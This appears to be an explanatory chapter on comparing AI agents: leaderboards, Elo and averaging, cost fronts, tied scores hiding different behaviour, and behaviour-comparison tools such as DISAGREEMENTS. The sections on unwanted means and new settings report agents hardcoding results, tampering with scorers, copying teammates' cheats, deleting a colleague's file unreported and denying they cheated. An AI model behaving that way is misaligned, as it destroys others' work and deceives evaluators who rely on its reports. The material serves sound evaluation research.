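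Marris and colleagues worry that anyone could flood a public leaderboard with similar prompts that favour one model, and deviation ratings would withstand this. But repetition can reflect how much a task matters to the user. If nine-tenths of a company's jobs are nearly identical invoices, the company wants the ranking to depend mostly on invoices. Lanctot and colleagues reject protection against copied tasks because it leaves the user no way to give important tasks more weight.

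### How Elo performed in a test

Marris and colleagues think no general numerical measure of a rating method's quality exists, so they defend their method by proving that it has certain properties. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) instead compared methods by experiment, starting from a known ranking of eight agents and measuring how quickly each method recovered it. In every round, the software chose a task and two agents, received a noisy score for each agent, and produced a new ranking.

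They ran this on 50 simulated tasks, each with its own variation on the true ranking. They also ran it on published results for eight players across 57 Atari games, including a human expert and a player that acted at random. The table shows the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order, averaged over 10,000 rounds. The simulated column is for tasks whose rankings mostly agreed with the true ranking.

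| Method | Simulated tasks | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Elo | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Nash averaging | 8.8% | 10.6% |

Soft Condorcet Optimization is a voting method that adjusts ratings to reduce disagreement with individual results. The two figures for Nash averaging come from slightly different versions of the method. The researchers concluded that Elo was a reliable choice for reducing ranking errors, despite its known theoretical failings. Plain averaging was the best method in one setting and the worst in the other.

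The Atari column needs some caution because Atari has no true ranking. Lanctot and colleagues used the order that disagreed least with the 57 separate game rankings, which is itself the result of a vote. Soft Condorcet Optimization had an advantage because it is designed to minimize almost the same disagreement. Averaging is not, so an "error" here may only mean that it gave large wins more credit. The averages also used scores scaled between the lowest and highest average in each game, so one extreme score could leave the other agents' scaled scores close together, as D's did to A's and B's.

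The simulation behind this result assumed a single true order, paired agents evenly, and included no copies, so cycles and duplicates had little chance to distort the ranking. The result therefore doesn't refute the objections to Elo. An engineer comparing a dozen distinct agents in a controlled tournament works under similar conditions and can reasonably use Elo or Bradley–Terry, as long as the opponents resemble the ones the agent will face. The objections matter more on a public leaderboard where one developer can enter many similar variants.

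### How two agent leaderboards rank their entries

*The Open Agent Leaderboard* ranks general-purpose agents by the plain average of their success rates on six benchmarks. Neither it nor the other main leaderboard for these agents ranks them by Elo. Success rates share a fixed scale, so adding a new agent can't reverse the order of two existing ones. Averaging counts a point of success in customer service the same as a point in research, and the benchmarks on which agents differ most have the most influence on the order. A buyer who needs an agent for one kind of work can use the results for individual benchmarks.

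Arena's agent leaderboard, which opened in June 2026, ranks models using sessions in which people do their own work, rather than votes or a fixed set of tasks. The software randomly assigns a model to each session, so a model can't score higher because users chose it for easier tasks. Arena measures several signals, such as whether the user marked the task as a success and whether the agent made good use of corrections. For each signal, it estimates how much better sessions go with a given model than with one drawn at random from the field. It then averages these estimates to get the overall score.

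Measuring models against the field average made their scores unstable. If three models complete 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks, the average is 60% and their scores are +10, 0 and −10. If a fourth model then completes 80%, the average rises to 65% and the first three scores fall to +5, −5 and −15. Each loses five points, so their order stays the same, but they appear to have got worse. According to *Arena AI Release Notes* from Releasebot, a service that collects software announcements, Arena switched on 18 November 2026 to anchoring the scores to a set of established models. It also introduced the Agent Arena Index for overall performance and six narrower indexes, including ones for coding and tool use. A separate Alignment Index, which counts failures such as unauthorised actions, is not part of the overall score.

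Redefining a signal can matter more than reweighting it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the score for following corrections used to count only whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. An agent that made ten mistakes and fixed nine could score 90%, while one that made no mistakes earned nothing. Since September, the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge. In October, Arena replaced a measure of how quickly agents recover from failed commands with one of how often their commands fail, and many models changed position. A signal on which all models score the same can't affect their order, whatever its weight. In November, Arena dropped the signal for calling tools that don't exist, because leading models now rarely do so.

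### Quality against cost

Cost is the hardest metric to fold into a single score, because the right exchange rate depends on what a finished task is worth to the user. Both leaderboards therefore show it separately and plot it against quality. The useful entries on such a plot form the Pareto front, the agents that no other agent matches or beats on every metric while being better on at least one. On 13 August 2026, before the changes to the index, Arena (2026) listed nine models on its front:

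| Model | Improvement over the field | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (High) | 12.19 points | $1.78 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) | 10.86 | $1.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (High) | 9.78 | $1.11 |
| GPT 5.5 (xHigh) | 8.90 | $0.97 |
| GPT 5.5 (High) | 7.73 | $0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.66 | $0.69 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 7.61 | $0.38 |
| GLM 5.2 (Max) | 6.74 | $0.21 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh) | 4.28 | $0.04 |

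Claude Fable 5 (High) ranked second overall, with a score of 12.01 and a cost of $2.18, but it isn't on the Pareto front because Claude Opus 5 (High) scored better and cost less. The real alternatives to the leader are the cheaper models, but someone working down the ranking would take Fable 5 as the second choice.

An agent can be on the front and still be a poor choice. Claude Opus 4.7 costs 31 cents more per task than Qwen3.8 Max and scores only 0.05 points higher, a difference that could easily be luck. A buyer can choose from the front by deciding how much an extra point is worth. If it is worth less than about 7 cents per task, the best choice is GPT 5.6 Luna. Between 7 and 20 cents it is GLM 5.2, between 20 and 31 cents Qwen3.8 Max, and above that Claude Opus 5. The other five aren't the best choice at any constant price per point, although GPT 5.6 Sol misses by less than a cent. For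 a buyer with a fixed budget of $1.20 per task, the best choice is instead Claude Opus 4.8.

The same calculation is easier to interpret on *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, where quality is a success rate. For every hundred tasks, its top entry solves 11 more than the fourth and costs $788 more, or about $72 for each extra success. It is the better choice if turning a failure into a success is worth more than $72. The fifth entry has the same success rate as the fourth but costs almost six times as much, so it isn't on the front.

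Those costs may differ from the buyer's own. On that leaderboard, failed runs cost 20% to 54% more than successful ones, so harder tasks would raise costs as well as lower the success rate. Arena found that some models with lower list prices cost more in practice because they take more steps or need more turns to satisfy the user. In its HarnessTax study of 21 combinations of model and coding harness, Arena also found that changing the harness could change the cost considerably, even when success rates were similar.

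Pareto fronts become less useful as the number of metrics grows. If 50 agents had unrelated scores on two metrics, four or five of them would be on the front on average. With three metrics it would be about 11, and with five about 28. Real metrics often rise and fall together, which leaves fewer agents on the front, but a comparison on a dozen metrics will still eliminate very few. It is more practical to set minimum standards for most of the metrics, such as no severe violations and a certain share of tasks solved on every run, and then draw the front for the remaining two.

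## How agents with the same score can behave differently

A ranking method uses only the metrics it is given, so it cannot distinguish two agents with identical metrics, even though they may behave very differently. For example, two agents can have the same average return even if their returns in individual episodes differ.

### One total, many ways to reach it

The return of an episode is a sum with one term for each step. Grouping the terms by situation and action, and then averaging over many episodes, gives

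expected return = Σ N(s, a) × r(s, a)

Here N(s, a) is the visit frequency, the average number of times per episode that the agent takes action a in situation s, and r(s, a) is the average reward for doing so. Two agents in the same environment have the same r and can differ only in N. A success rate is the special case where only a successful finish earns a reward, so nothing before the finish adds to the score.

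Take two delivery robots that never fail and never hit anything, so each delivery earns them 10 points minus 1 for each minute. The steady robot always takes four minutes. The uneven robot takes two minutes on half its trips and six on the other half. Their average returns are

steady: 10 − 4 = 6

uneven: ½ × (10 − 2) + ½ × (10 − 6) = 6

If parcels must arrive within five minutes, the steady robot is always on time and the uneven one is late half the time. If the limit is three minutes, the steady robot is always late, so the uneven one is the better choice.

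Now suppose that the uneven robot's quick trips go through a crowded corridor, where people have to step out of its way, and its slow trips go round the outside of the building. These are the visit frequencies per delivery:

| | Reward | Steady robot | Uneven robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes in the back corridor | −1 each | 4 | 0 |
| Minutes in the crowded corridor | −1 each | 0 | 1 |
| Minutes on the long way round | −1 each | 0 | 3 |
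| Deliveries | +10 each | 1 | 1 |
| Expected return | | 6 | 6 |

At 100 deliveries a day, the uneven robot spends 100 minutes a day pushing through the crowd. Each minute subtracts one point wherever the robot spends it, so the crowd has no effect on the total. More detailed statistics on the returns wouldn't show the time spent in the crowd either. Their standard deviation separates the steady robot (0) from the uneven one (2), but a third robot that took two or six minutes through empty corridors would have the same returns as the uneven robot.

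A very large number of policies can have the same average return. In a building with 100 junctions and three exits from each, a policy assigns a probability to each exit. The three probabilities at a junction add up to 1, so two can be chosen freely, which makes 200 free numbers for the whole building. Fixing the average return adds one equation and usually leaves 199. The highest possible return is an exception because only the best policies reach it, though there can still be more than one best policy if two routes are equally short.

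Most of these differences, such as which side of a pillar a robot passes, don't matter. The arithmetic proves that you can't work out an agent's behaviour from its score alone, but not that two tied agents will differ in a way their user would notice.

### Trade-offs inside an average

The overall score of a language-model agent is often an average of several scores, so a large gain on one of them can barely raise the average. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) brings together fourteen studies of agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers and pumps. All fourteen extend the same benchmark. The paper identifies three comparisons where a single score would mislead someone choosing an agent.

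In the clearest example, a team ran the same planning model on 40 tasks with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking before it answers. The two versions had similar overall scores. With reasoning on, the clarity score rose from 61% to 92%, while the scores for retrieving the right data and for using the right agents in the right order stayed the same. The time per task also rose, from 15.1 to 18.3 seconds.

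If six criteria counted equally, a 31-point gain in clarity would raise the average by only about 5 points, which could be mistaken for luck on 40 tasks. The gain in clarity itself is about three and a half standard errors, if the marks are shares of the 40 tasks, so it is probably real. Invented claims also fell, from 12% to 5%, but by only about one standard error. An engineer who reads every answer would probably accept a three-second wait for clearer ones. If the answers go straight into another program, the wait may not be worth it.

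Another team compared an agent that plans and carries out each request from scratch with a design in which a supervisor passes work to specialists and reuses earlier results. The two did about equally well on single questions. In longer conversations, the supervisor design took 145 seconds to answer the first question and an average of 34 seconds for each later one. A benchmark of single questions can't measure this saving because it has no follow-ups. It is less clear how much faster the supervisor design is than the other agent, because the paper's main text presents a ratio of 4.2 as the gap between the two, but the appendix calculates it from the supervisor design's own first and later turns. The supervisor design also used about 30% more tokens.

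The third comparison, between two search strategies, differs from the others because the scores weren't equal. On ten tasks, an agent that searched its documents once got 50% to 68% of the marks in 9 to 20 seconds. One that searched in several steps got about 90%, but it took around two minutes and used 4.5 to 10 times as many tokens. An operator responding to an alarm might still prefer the less accurate agent because it answers sooner.

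In another example from the collection, a team trained two small models to remember the available tools so that the harness no longer had to list them in every prompt. Afterwards, one model kept 80% of its earlier accuracy on general multiple-choice questions and the other kept 61%. The benchmark's maintenance tasks don't test general knowledge, so a buyer would discover the loss only by using the agent for other work.

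Patel and colleagues describe all fourteen studies as unpublished implementation reports, and several were student projects. The studies are better evidence that a score can fail to reflect a trade-off than of how large such trade-offs usually are.

### Success by unwanted means

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* describes how the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. It scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

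Language-model agents take similar shortcuts, and a success rate usually counts them as successes. Kapoor and colleagues looked for shortcuts in the logs of 1,634 runs from their leaderboard, covering three benchmarks. On AssistantBench, which tests how well agents find information on the web, agents found the benchmark's answers in eight cases, either on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, or in a research paper. Other agents guessed from common patterns and sometimes scored higher than they would have by searching. On the other two benchmarks, both scientific, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs so that the tests would pass.

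Failures that get the same score can differ even more. A web agent scores zero whether it gives no answer or leaks a user's credit card details while looking for one. In the flight-booking tasks, some agents paid with the wrong card. Agents on AssistantBench are also told not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even though it had found the right information. It then got the same score as an agent that had found nothing.

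Eight looked-up answers would hardly change a ranking. The models in the study date from 2025. The researchers checked a sample of the flagged runs by hand, but their search may have missed other shortcuts.

A better test would change how much agents cheat and see whether their success rate changes. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from four developers multi-step tasks in which they could cheat by skipping a verification step, working out the answer from stray metadata, or tampering with the functions that scored them. Simple changes to the test environment then made cheating harder. Thaman reports that the share of runs with cheating fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and that task success did not get worse. Someone who saw only the success rates could not have told which results came from the agents that cheated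 more often.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a leaderboard that gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models listed, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

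Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so gaps of a few points between the leading models may be luck. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% can't be luck, but it may partly reflect ability, because an agent that can do a job properly has less reason to cheat.

The cheating rate is a summary score too, so it can also hide differences. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have a rate of 4.1%, but they may cheat in different scenarios. Deleting a colleague's file also adds as much to the rate as taking a shortcut that harms nobody. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so a buyer can look beyond the overall rate. A low cheating rate is also no guide to other hazards. According to Faisal, Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far more often than the leaders, but Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious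 instructions hidden in the material they read.

What counts as cheating depends partly on how the tester words the task. Minh Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which the instructions said that GPT-6 Astra was being evaluated on "your ability" to play chess. The agent used Stockfish, a powerful chess program, in all 20 attempts. When Hoang linked the phrase to a definition that limited the agent's ability to its own knowledge and reasoning, it used Stockfish in none of five attempts. The samples are small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

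Clear rules don't always prevent cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the non-profit research institute MIRI, describes agents that cheat despite instructions not to, even while mentioning those instructions in their reasoning. Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated isn't a reliable check either. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five leading models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked.

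### Differences that appear only in new settings

A situation that an agent never visits during a test has no effect on its score. If a delivery robot always avoids the canteen, for example, its score doesn't depend on what it would do there. Two agents can therefore make exactly the same moves throughout a test and still behave differently afterwards.

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the player gets a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents became good at reaching it. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles.

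If the coin is always at the right-hand end of a training level, an agent that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right-hand end would make the same moves. No metric calculated from those levels, such as return, success rate or episode length, could separate them, and neither could complete recordings of their play. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers wanted. In another of their games, agents earned reward by opening chests, and each chest required a key. The agents had trained where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful they collected more than they could use.

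The researchers deliberately arranged the training levels so that two goals would coincide. Their results therefore show that the problem can happen, but not how common it is. Once they knew about the problem, they could make it less common fairly easily by placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels.

More recent work has found something similar with cheating in language-model agents. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that hardly ever cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses cheating only while they can still solve the task honestly. If so, two agents could both have a cheating rate near zero on a card because the test was easy for them, but cheat at different rates on harder work.

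Other agents can also change how an agent behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents in total. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When agents moved to a new problem with no record of anyone else's attempts, 70% cheated again if they had previously seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

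In that last comparison, the agents had the same kind of task and differed only in what they had seen earlier. A buyer who tests each agent alone and then has several work on a shared project is using them in conditions the test didn't cover. Vaid also found that most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, so a filter that catches the first cheat may not stop the others.

### Teammates with nearly equal scores

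A score can also leave out the experience of a person working alongside the agent. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Human-AI Collaboration*, using a browser game in which a person and an agent move around a circular field and catch moving targets worth up to 15 points. Their shared goal was to get the highest team score.

The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States and analysed the 287 who gave complete responses. Each person played a round with each of two agents, rated both agents and said which they preferred. Each person did this once with at most five targets on the field at a time and once with at most 15.

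All five agents in the study used the same planner, which works out the best sequence of up to three catches. The differences came from rules that the researchers added to it:

| Agent | Added rule | Preferred, 5 targets | Preferred, 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | None | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves targets the person is already going for | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | As Omit, and stays in the other half of the field | 49% | 68% |
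| Delay | As Omit, and pauses before choosing a new target | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | As Omit, and goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

Each percentage is the share of comparisons that the agent won against any of the others.

Ignorant and Omit are the most informative pair because they differ in only one rule. With five targets, teams that included Ignorant had the highest average score, with Omit's teams close behind. With 15 targets, Omit's teams were slightly ahead, but there was no good evidence of a real difference. Yet when people compared the two directly, 82% preferred Omit with five targets and 71% with 15. If the researchers spread the pairs evenly, about 29 people made each comparison, so the 71% has a margin of error of about 17 points, which still puts it above half.

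The Ignorant agent scored the most points of any agent, but its human partners scored the fewest of any agent's partners, partly because it took targets they were already chasing. The combined score doesn't show this difference, just as the delivery robot's total time doesn't show the crowded corridor.

Mayer and colleagues then looked at which measurements predicted people's choices. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well models with and without an effect fit the data. A factor above 100 is very strong evidence for the effect, and one below 3 is weak. The factors for the person's own score and the agent's score were both below 3. But people preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own (a factor of 7 with five targets and over 100 with 15). With five targets, people also avoided agents that took targets the person was chasing (a factor over 100).

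Predictions based on scores, stolen targets and crossed paths were right 62% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Predictions based on eight ratings, such as whether the agent was fun or felt like part of a team, were right 84% of the time with five targets and 81% with 15. The comparison unfairly favours the ratings because people gave them in the same sitting as their choice, so anyone who already had a favourite could have rated it higher to match.

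This was a 25-minute session with simple agents, and people might feel differently after a month of working together. Their preferences also depended on the setting. Bottom-Feeder was the most popular agent when targets were scarce, because it left the valuable ones to the person, but it ranked fourth when targets were plentiful. Still, the results fairly clearly favor Omit over Ignorant, because Omit is more considerate, most people would rather play with it, and it lowers the team's score little or not at all. A list sorted by team score would have put Ignorant first in one of the two settings.

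### Would a better metric solve the problem?

A defender of summary scores could reply that in all of these cases the evaluators had simply chosen the wrong metric. There is a good deal of truth in this. If two agents behave differently, some situation and action must occur more often with one of them, or in a different pattern, and an evaluator can measure it. Each of the differences has a metric that would show it:

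| Difference | A metric that shows it | How researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer answers | A separate mark for clarity | They marked each criterion separately |
| Looked-up answers | Share of runs that use the benchmark's answers | They searched the logs |
| Running past the coin | Success with the coin in random places | They moved the coin |
| Taking a partner's targets | Number of targets taken | They built an agent that ignored its partner |

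Adding a metric to the reward can separate agents that had the same score, but it can also create new ties. Suppose the delivery robots now lose 2 extra points for each minute in the crowded corridor. The steady robot still averages 6, and the uneven one falls to 4. But a robot that always takes the two-minute route through the crowd would also average 10 − 2 − 2 × 2 = 4. It spends twice as long in the crowd as the uneven robot, though it never takes six minutes over a delivery. Showing minutes in the crowd in a separate column would distinguish all three robots, but it would make the card longer.

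The bigger difficulty, shown in the last column of the table, is that someone had to suspect or look for each difference before there was a metric for it. Making an existing metric stricter is not always a good substitute for knowing what to look for. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where it was easy to cheat, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program or editing the test files. Adding hidden tests, an obvious way to tighten the success rate, improved detection only minimally. A language model that judged the solutions was highly effective, but only in clear-cut cases, and someone had to tell it what to look for.

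Even a deliberate search can miss cheating or other failures. NIST, the US standards agency, searched agents' transcripts for cheating and had people confirm every case it reported, but it warns that its search tool may have missed others. Anthropic says that some AI models in its audits may have lower failure rates only because the testers didn't find the version of a scenario most likely to make them fail. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. A zero on a card can therefore mean that an agent is safe, or that nobody has yet run a test that would reveal the failure.

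The reply works best for a job whose users already know everything they care about, which may be true of a robot that sorts parts inside a closed cage. For a less familiar job, an evaluator should spend part of the testing budget comparing what the tied agents do, without deciding in advance what to count. Anything important the evaluator finds can then be added to the card as a column.

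## Comparing what agents do side by side

Two agents with the same score may differ only in a few moments scattered over hours of activity. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. A complete recording would contain almost nothing of interest, and many viewers would stop paying attention before anything happened. Anyone comparing the agents' behaviour therefore has to choose which moments to watch.

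### Clips of one agent at a time

HIGHLIGHTS is a program that makes a short video of an agent's most important moments, much as scouting agencies do for athletes. It relies on the agent's Q-values. Q(s, a) is the agent's own estimate of the reward it will collect if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy from then on. The importance of a situation is the difference between the best and worst actions available there:

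I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a junction. It expects 6 points if it turns left, 5.5 if it turns right, and −4 if it drives straight into a wall. The importance of the junction is 6 − (−4) = 10, but nearly all of this comes from an action no competent robot would take. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the measure is sensitive to the number of possible actions. Some later versions subtract the value of the second-best action instead of the worst, which gives this junction an importance of 0.5.

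In the experiments, the program ran 50 simulated games and kept five clips of 40 steps each. Whenever it found a more important situation, that clip replaced the least important of the five. The five most important moments can easily be nearly identical, so the variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces only that one. A robot's video might then show a near miss in the canteen and a wrong turn by the lift, instead of five near misses.

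People watched summaries of agents that played Mrs. Pacman with varying skill, then chose one to play for them. They picked the better agent significantly more often from HIGHLIGHTS videos than from random clips or the first clips of a game, and more varied summaries improved their choices further. Researchers still use HIGHLIGHTS videos as a baseline, as in the user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025), which summarises policies in text.

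HIGHLIGHTS makes each agent's video without reference to the other agent, which makes it hard to use for comparison. Two good delivery robots will probably both treat a person stepping out of the lift as an important moment, and both will stop. Their videos could look almost identical even if the robots drive differently everywhere else. If the videos show different places, the viewer can't see what each robot would have done in the places shown in the other's video.

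### Finding the points where two agents part

Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don’t Think So*, designed an algorithm for this purpose, called DISAGREEMENTS. It looks for disagreement states, which are situations where two agents would choose different actions. Unlike VISITOR's decision point view, it checks both agents' choices in exactly the same situation. It needs a simulator that can return to a saved moment, and it works like this:

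1. One agent, the leader, plays a game. At every step, the program also looks up which action the other agent would take.
2. When the two choices differ, the program saves the situation and lets the other agent play on alone for a few steps, recording where it goes.
3. The program returns to the saved situation, and the leader carries on with its game until the next disagreement. The leader's own next few steps complete the pair.
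4. After ten games, the agents swap roles and the program repeats the process.
5. The program ranks all the splits and makes a video of the top five for each choice of leader, with both agents on screen together.

Swapping roles matters because the leader determines which situations come up. If one robot always avoids the canteen, the program can still put it there when the other robot leads and goes in.

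To rank the splits, the program compares the places where the two agents end up. It rescales each agent's Q-values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The value an agent gives to a situation, V(s), is its highest rescaled Q-value there. The program adds the two agents' values for each end state and takes the difference:

importance = |[V₁(e₁) + V₂(e₁)] − [V₁(e₂) + V₂(e₂)]|

Here e₁ and e₂ are where the first and second agents end up. Suppose that, a few steps after a split, robot A is close to the office and robot B is waiting for the lift. A values the two places at 0.9 and 0.4, and B values them at 0.8 and 0.5. The totals are 1.7 and 0.9, so the importance is the difference, 0.8. If the robots had passed a pillar on opposite sides and met again behind it, the importance would be 0.

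Amitai and Amir judge a disagreement between agents by its results, because each agent may rate the other's action as poor even when the two paths soon rejoin and the choice has no lasting effect. To avoid repetition, the program also rejects clips that start or end in the same situation as another clip, or that overlap too much with one.

### What the ranking can miss

All the values in the formula are the agents' own estimates, which can be badly wrong. *Why did my AI agent lose?*, by Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, gives the example of an agent trained for a strategy game that was considering two purchases differing by a single marine, the least powerful unit in the game. The agent estimated a 98.7% chance of winning with one purchase and 0.5% with the other. A measure based on differences in value would rank this decision near the top, although the most likely explanation is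 a fault in the agent's predictions. That ranking would help a developer looking for bugs, but it would mislead a buyer who took the decision as a turning point in the game.

Errors that both agents share are harder to find. If neither robot's training penalised driving through crowds, neither will rate ending up in one as worse. A disagreement in which one robot takthe crowded corridor and the other takes an empty one could then get an importance near zero and never appear in the video.

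Rescaling can also give one agent much more influence than the other. Suppose robot B's Q-values normally run from 0 to 10. Rescaling would turn values of 8 and 4 into 0.8 and 0.4, a difference of 0.4. If B once estimated −90 at the top of a staircase, the same two values would become 0.98 and 0.94. The difference would shrink to 0.04, giving B a tenth of its previous influence.

The formula has another weakness when the agents value different outcomes. Suppose A values its own end state at 0.9 and B's at 0.5, while B values its own at 0.9 and A's at 0.5. Each end state's total is 1.4, so the importance is 0, even though each agent strongly prefers its own route. Adding the sizes of the two agents' preferences, 0.4 and 0.4, would give 0.8. In the first version of *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) described a similar measure for the two actions at the moment of the split. The measure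 they used in their experiments favours splits where both agents agree on who did better, so its videos are more likely to show differences in skill than in preference.

Other ways of choosing moments might make up for some of this. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses criteria beyond the largest differences in value and can show sequences of relevant situations as well as single moments. According to the first version of Amitai and Amir's paper, the user study of that approach did not establish which criterion was best, but people understood an agent's abilities most accurately from a combination of criteria.

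### Choosing between three frogs

Amitai and Amir first tested whether DISAGREEMENTS helps people find the better of two agents. The agents played Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river. All three played reasonably well:

| Agent | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2,000 episodes | 110,000 |
| Limited vision | 2,000 episodes, with a poorer view of approaching cars | 55,000 |
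| Mid-range | 1,000 episodes | 50,000 |

The researchers recruited 74 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to watch HIGHLIGHTS or DISAGREEMENTS videos. For each of the three pairs of agents, participants picked the agent they thought was better and explained why. Each correct answer earned them a ten-cent bonus.

The DISAGREEMENTS group did better than the HIGHLIGHTS group on every pair of agents. The p-values were 0.018 for the two weaker agents and, for the comparisons with the expert, presumably 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ (the paper prints "1.6⁻⁵" and "1.7⁻⁵"). With about 37 people in each group, these imply that the success rates differed by roughly 40 to 50 percentage points in the comparisons with the expert and by about 15 to 30 points for the two weaker agents. Even if everyone in the DISAGREEMENTS group picked the expert, the HIGHLIGHTS group can't have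 picked it much more than 60% of the time.

Comments from the HIGHLIGHTS group suggest why it did so badly. Several clips of competent play looked much alike, but one showed the expert jumping between logs. One viewer called the expert "very indecisive" and thought the mid-range agent had a plan. The expert scored more than twice as many points as the mid-range agent, and Amitai and Amir suspect that this single clip turned viewers against it.

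People in the HIGHLIGHTS group were not significantly less confident in their choices or less satisfied with the videos than people in the other group. An evaluator therefore can't use a viewer's confidence as evidence that a video was informative.

The improvement with DISAGREEMENTS might come partly from the layout and not from the choice of moments, because it put both agents on screen at once while HIGHLIGHTS used separate videos. People who watched DISAGREEMENTS also saw each agent in ten clips instead of five, because they got one video with each agent as leader. Showing a third group random disagreements in the same layout would have separated these effects from the effect of choosing the moments. The average scores come from only ten games per agent, which is enough to identify the expert but may not be enough to show that the limited-vision agent is better than the mid-range one.

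### Describing three drivers

The second experiment was closer to choosing between tied agents, because no agent was best. Amitai and Amir trained three agents to drive on a simulated highway, each with a different reward. All three were rewarded for avoiding collisions. One was also rewarded for speed and a clear lane ahead, another for keeping away from the nearest vehicles, and the third for speed and staying in the rightmost lane.

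This time, 45 people watched both kinds of video. They compared two pairs of agents with each method and answered two questions about each pair, such as which driver gave more priority to keeping its distance. The researchers took the correct answers from the agents' reward functions.

The results were mixed. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for the pair of the distance-keeper and the right-lane driver (p = 0.014), but mostly because every HIGHLIGHTS clip of the distance-keeper happened to show it in the rightmost lane, which made it look like the right-lane driver. On one question about the other pair, DISAGREEMENTS did worse, though not significantly (p = 0.187). Some of its clips showed the clear-lane driver with no vehicle ahead, driving faster than the right-lane driver, and viewers took it to be less concerned about distance.

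Viewers had no clear preference either. Most found the two methods equally beneficial. Among the rest, more people thought DISAGREEMENTS was helpful and free of irrelevant material, but more found HIGHLIGHTS pleasant to watch.

With only five clips, chance in the selection can change the impression an agent makes, as happened with both methods here. The answer key is also debatable, because a reward describes what the designers encouraged and not necessarily what the agent learned. If an agent rewarded for a clear lane mostly drives fast, a viewer who accurately calls it a fast driver is marked wrong. It would be safer to measure each agent's speed and following distance over many episodes and mark the answers against those measurements.

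### Separating preference from ability

A buyer can have two quite different reasons to care about a disagreement. One robot may be worse at its job, or both may be good at it and go about it differently. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object that earlier comparisons treated every difference as one of ability. They collect disagreements in the same way as Amitai and Amir, but keep only those that meet three conditions:

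| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Both agents are confident in their choice | Average confidence is above a threshold, such as 0.8 |
| Both see about the same potential in the situation | Their values for it differ by less than about 0.1 |
| Each is about equally satisfied with where it ends up | Their values for their own end states differ by less than about 0.1 |

The robots whose preferences cancelled out in the earlier formula would meet the third condition, because each values its own end state at 0.9. If one robot valued its end state at 0.9 and the other at 0.4, the method would treat the disagreement as a difference in ability and discard it.

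The program then compares each feature of the end states, such as a car's position, speed and steering angle. If a statistical test finds a reliable difference between the agents in some feature, the program describes it using a template sentence, for example that agent A prefers to end up at higher speeds than agent B. Unlike video, this method also works for tasks that have no visual display.

Gajcin and colleagues applied the method to a car that has to merge into a lane where another car is driving. The reward is 1,000 for merging and −1,000 for a crash. The car can slow down and merge behind the other one, or speed up and merge in front. A cautious driver and a fast one could therefore have the same success rate.

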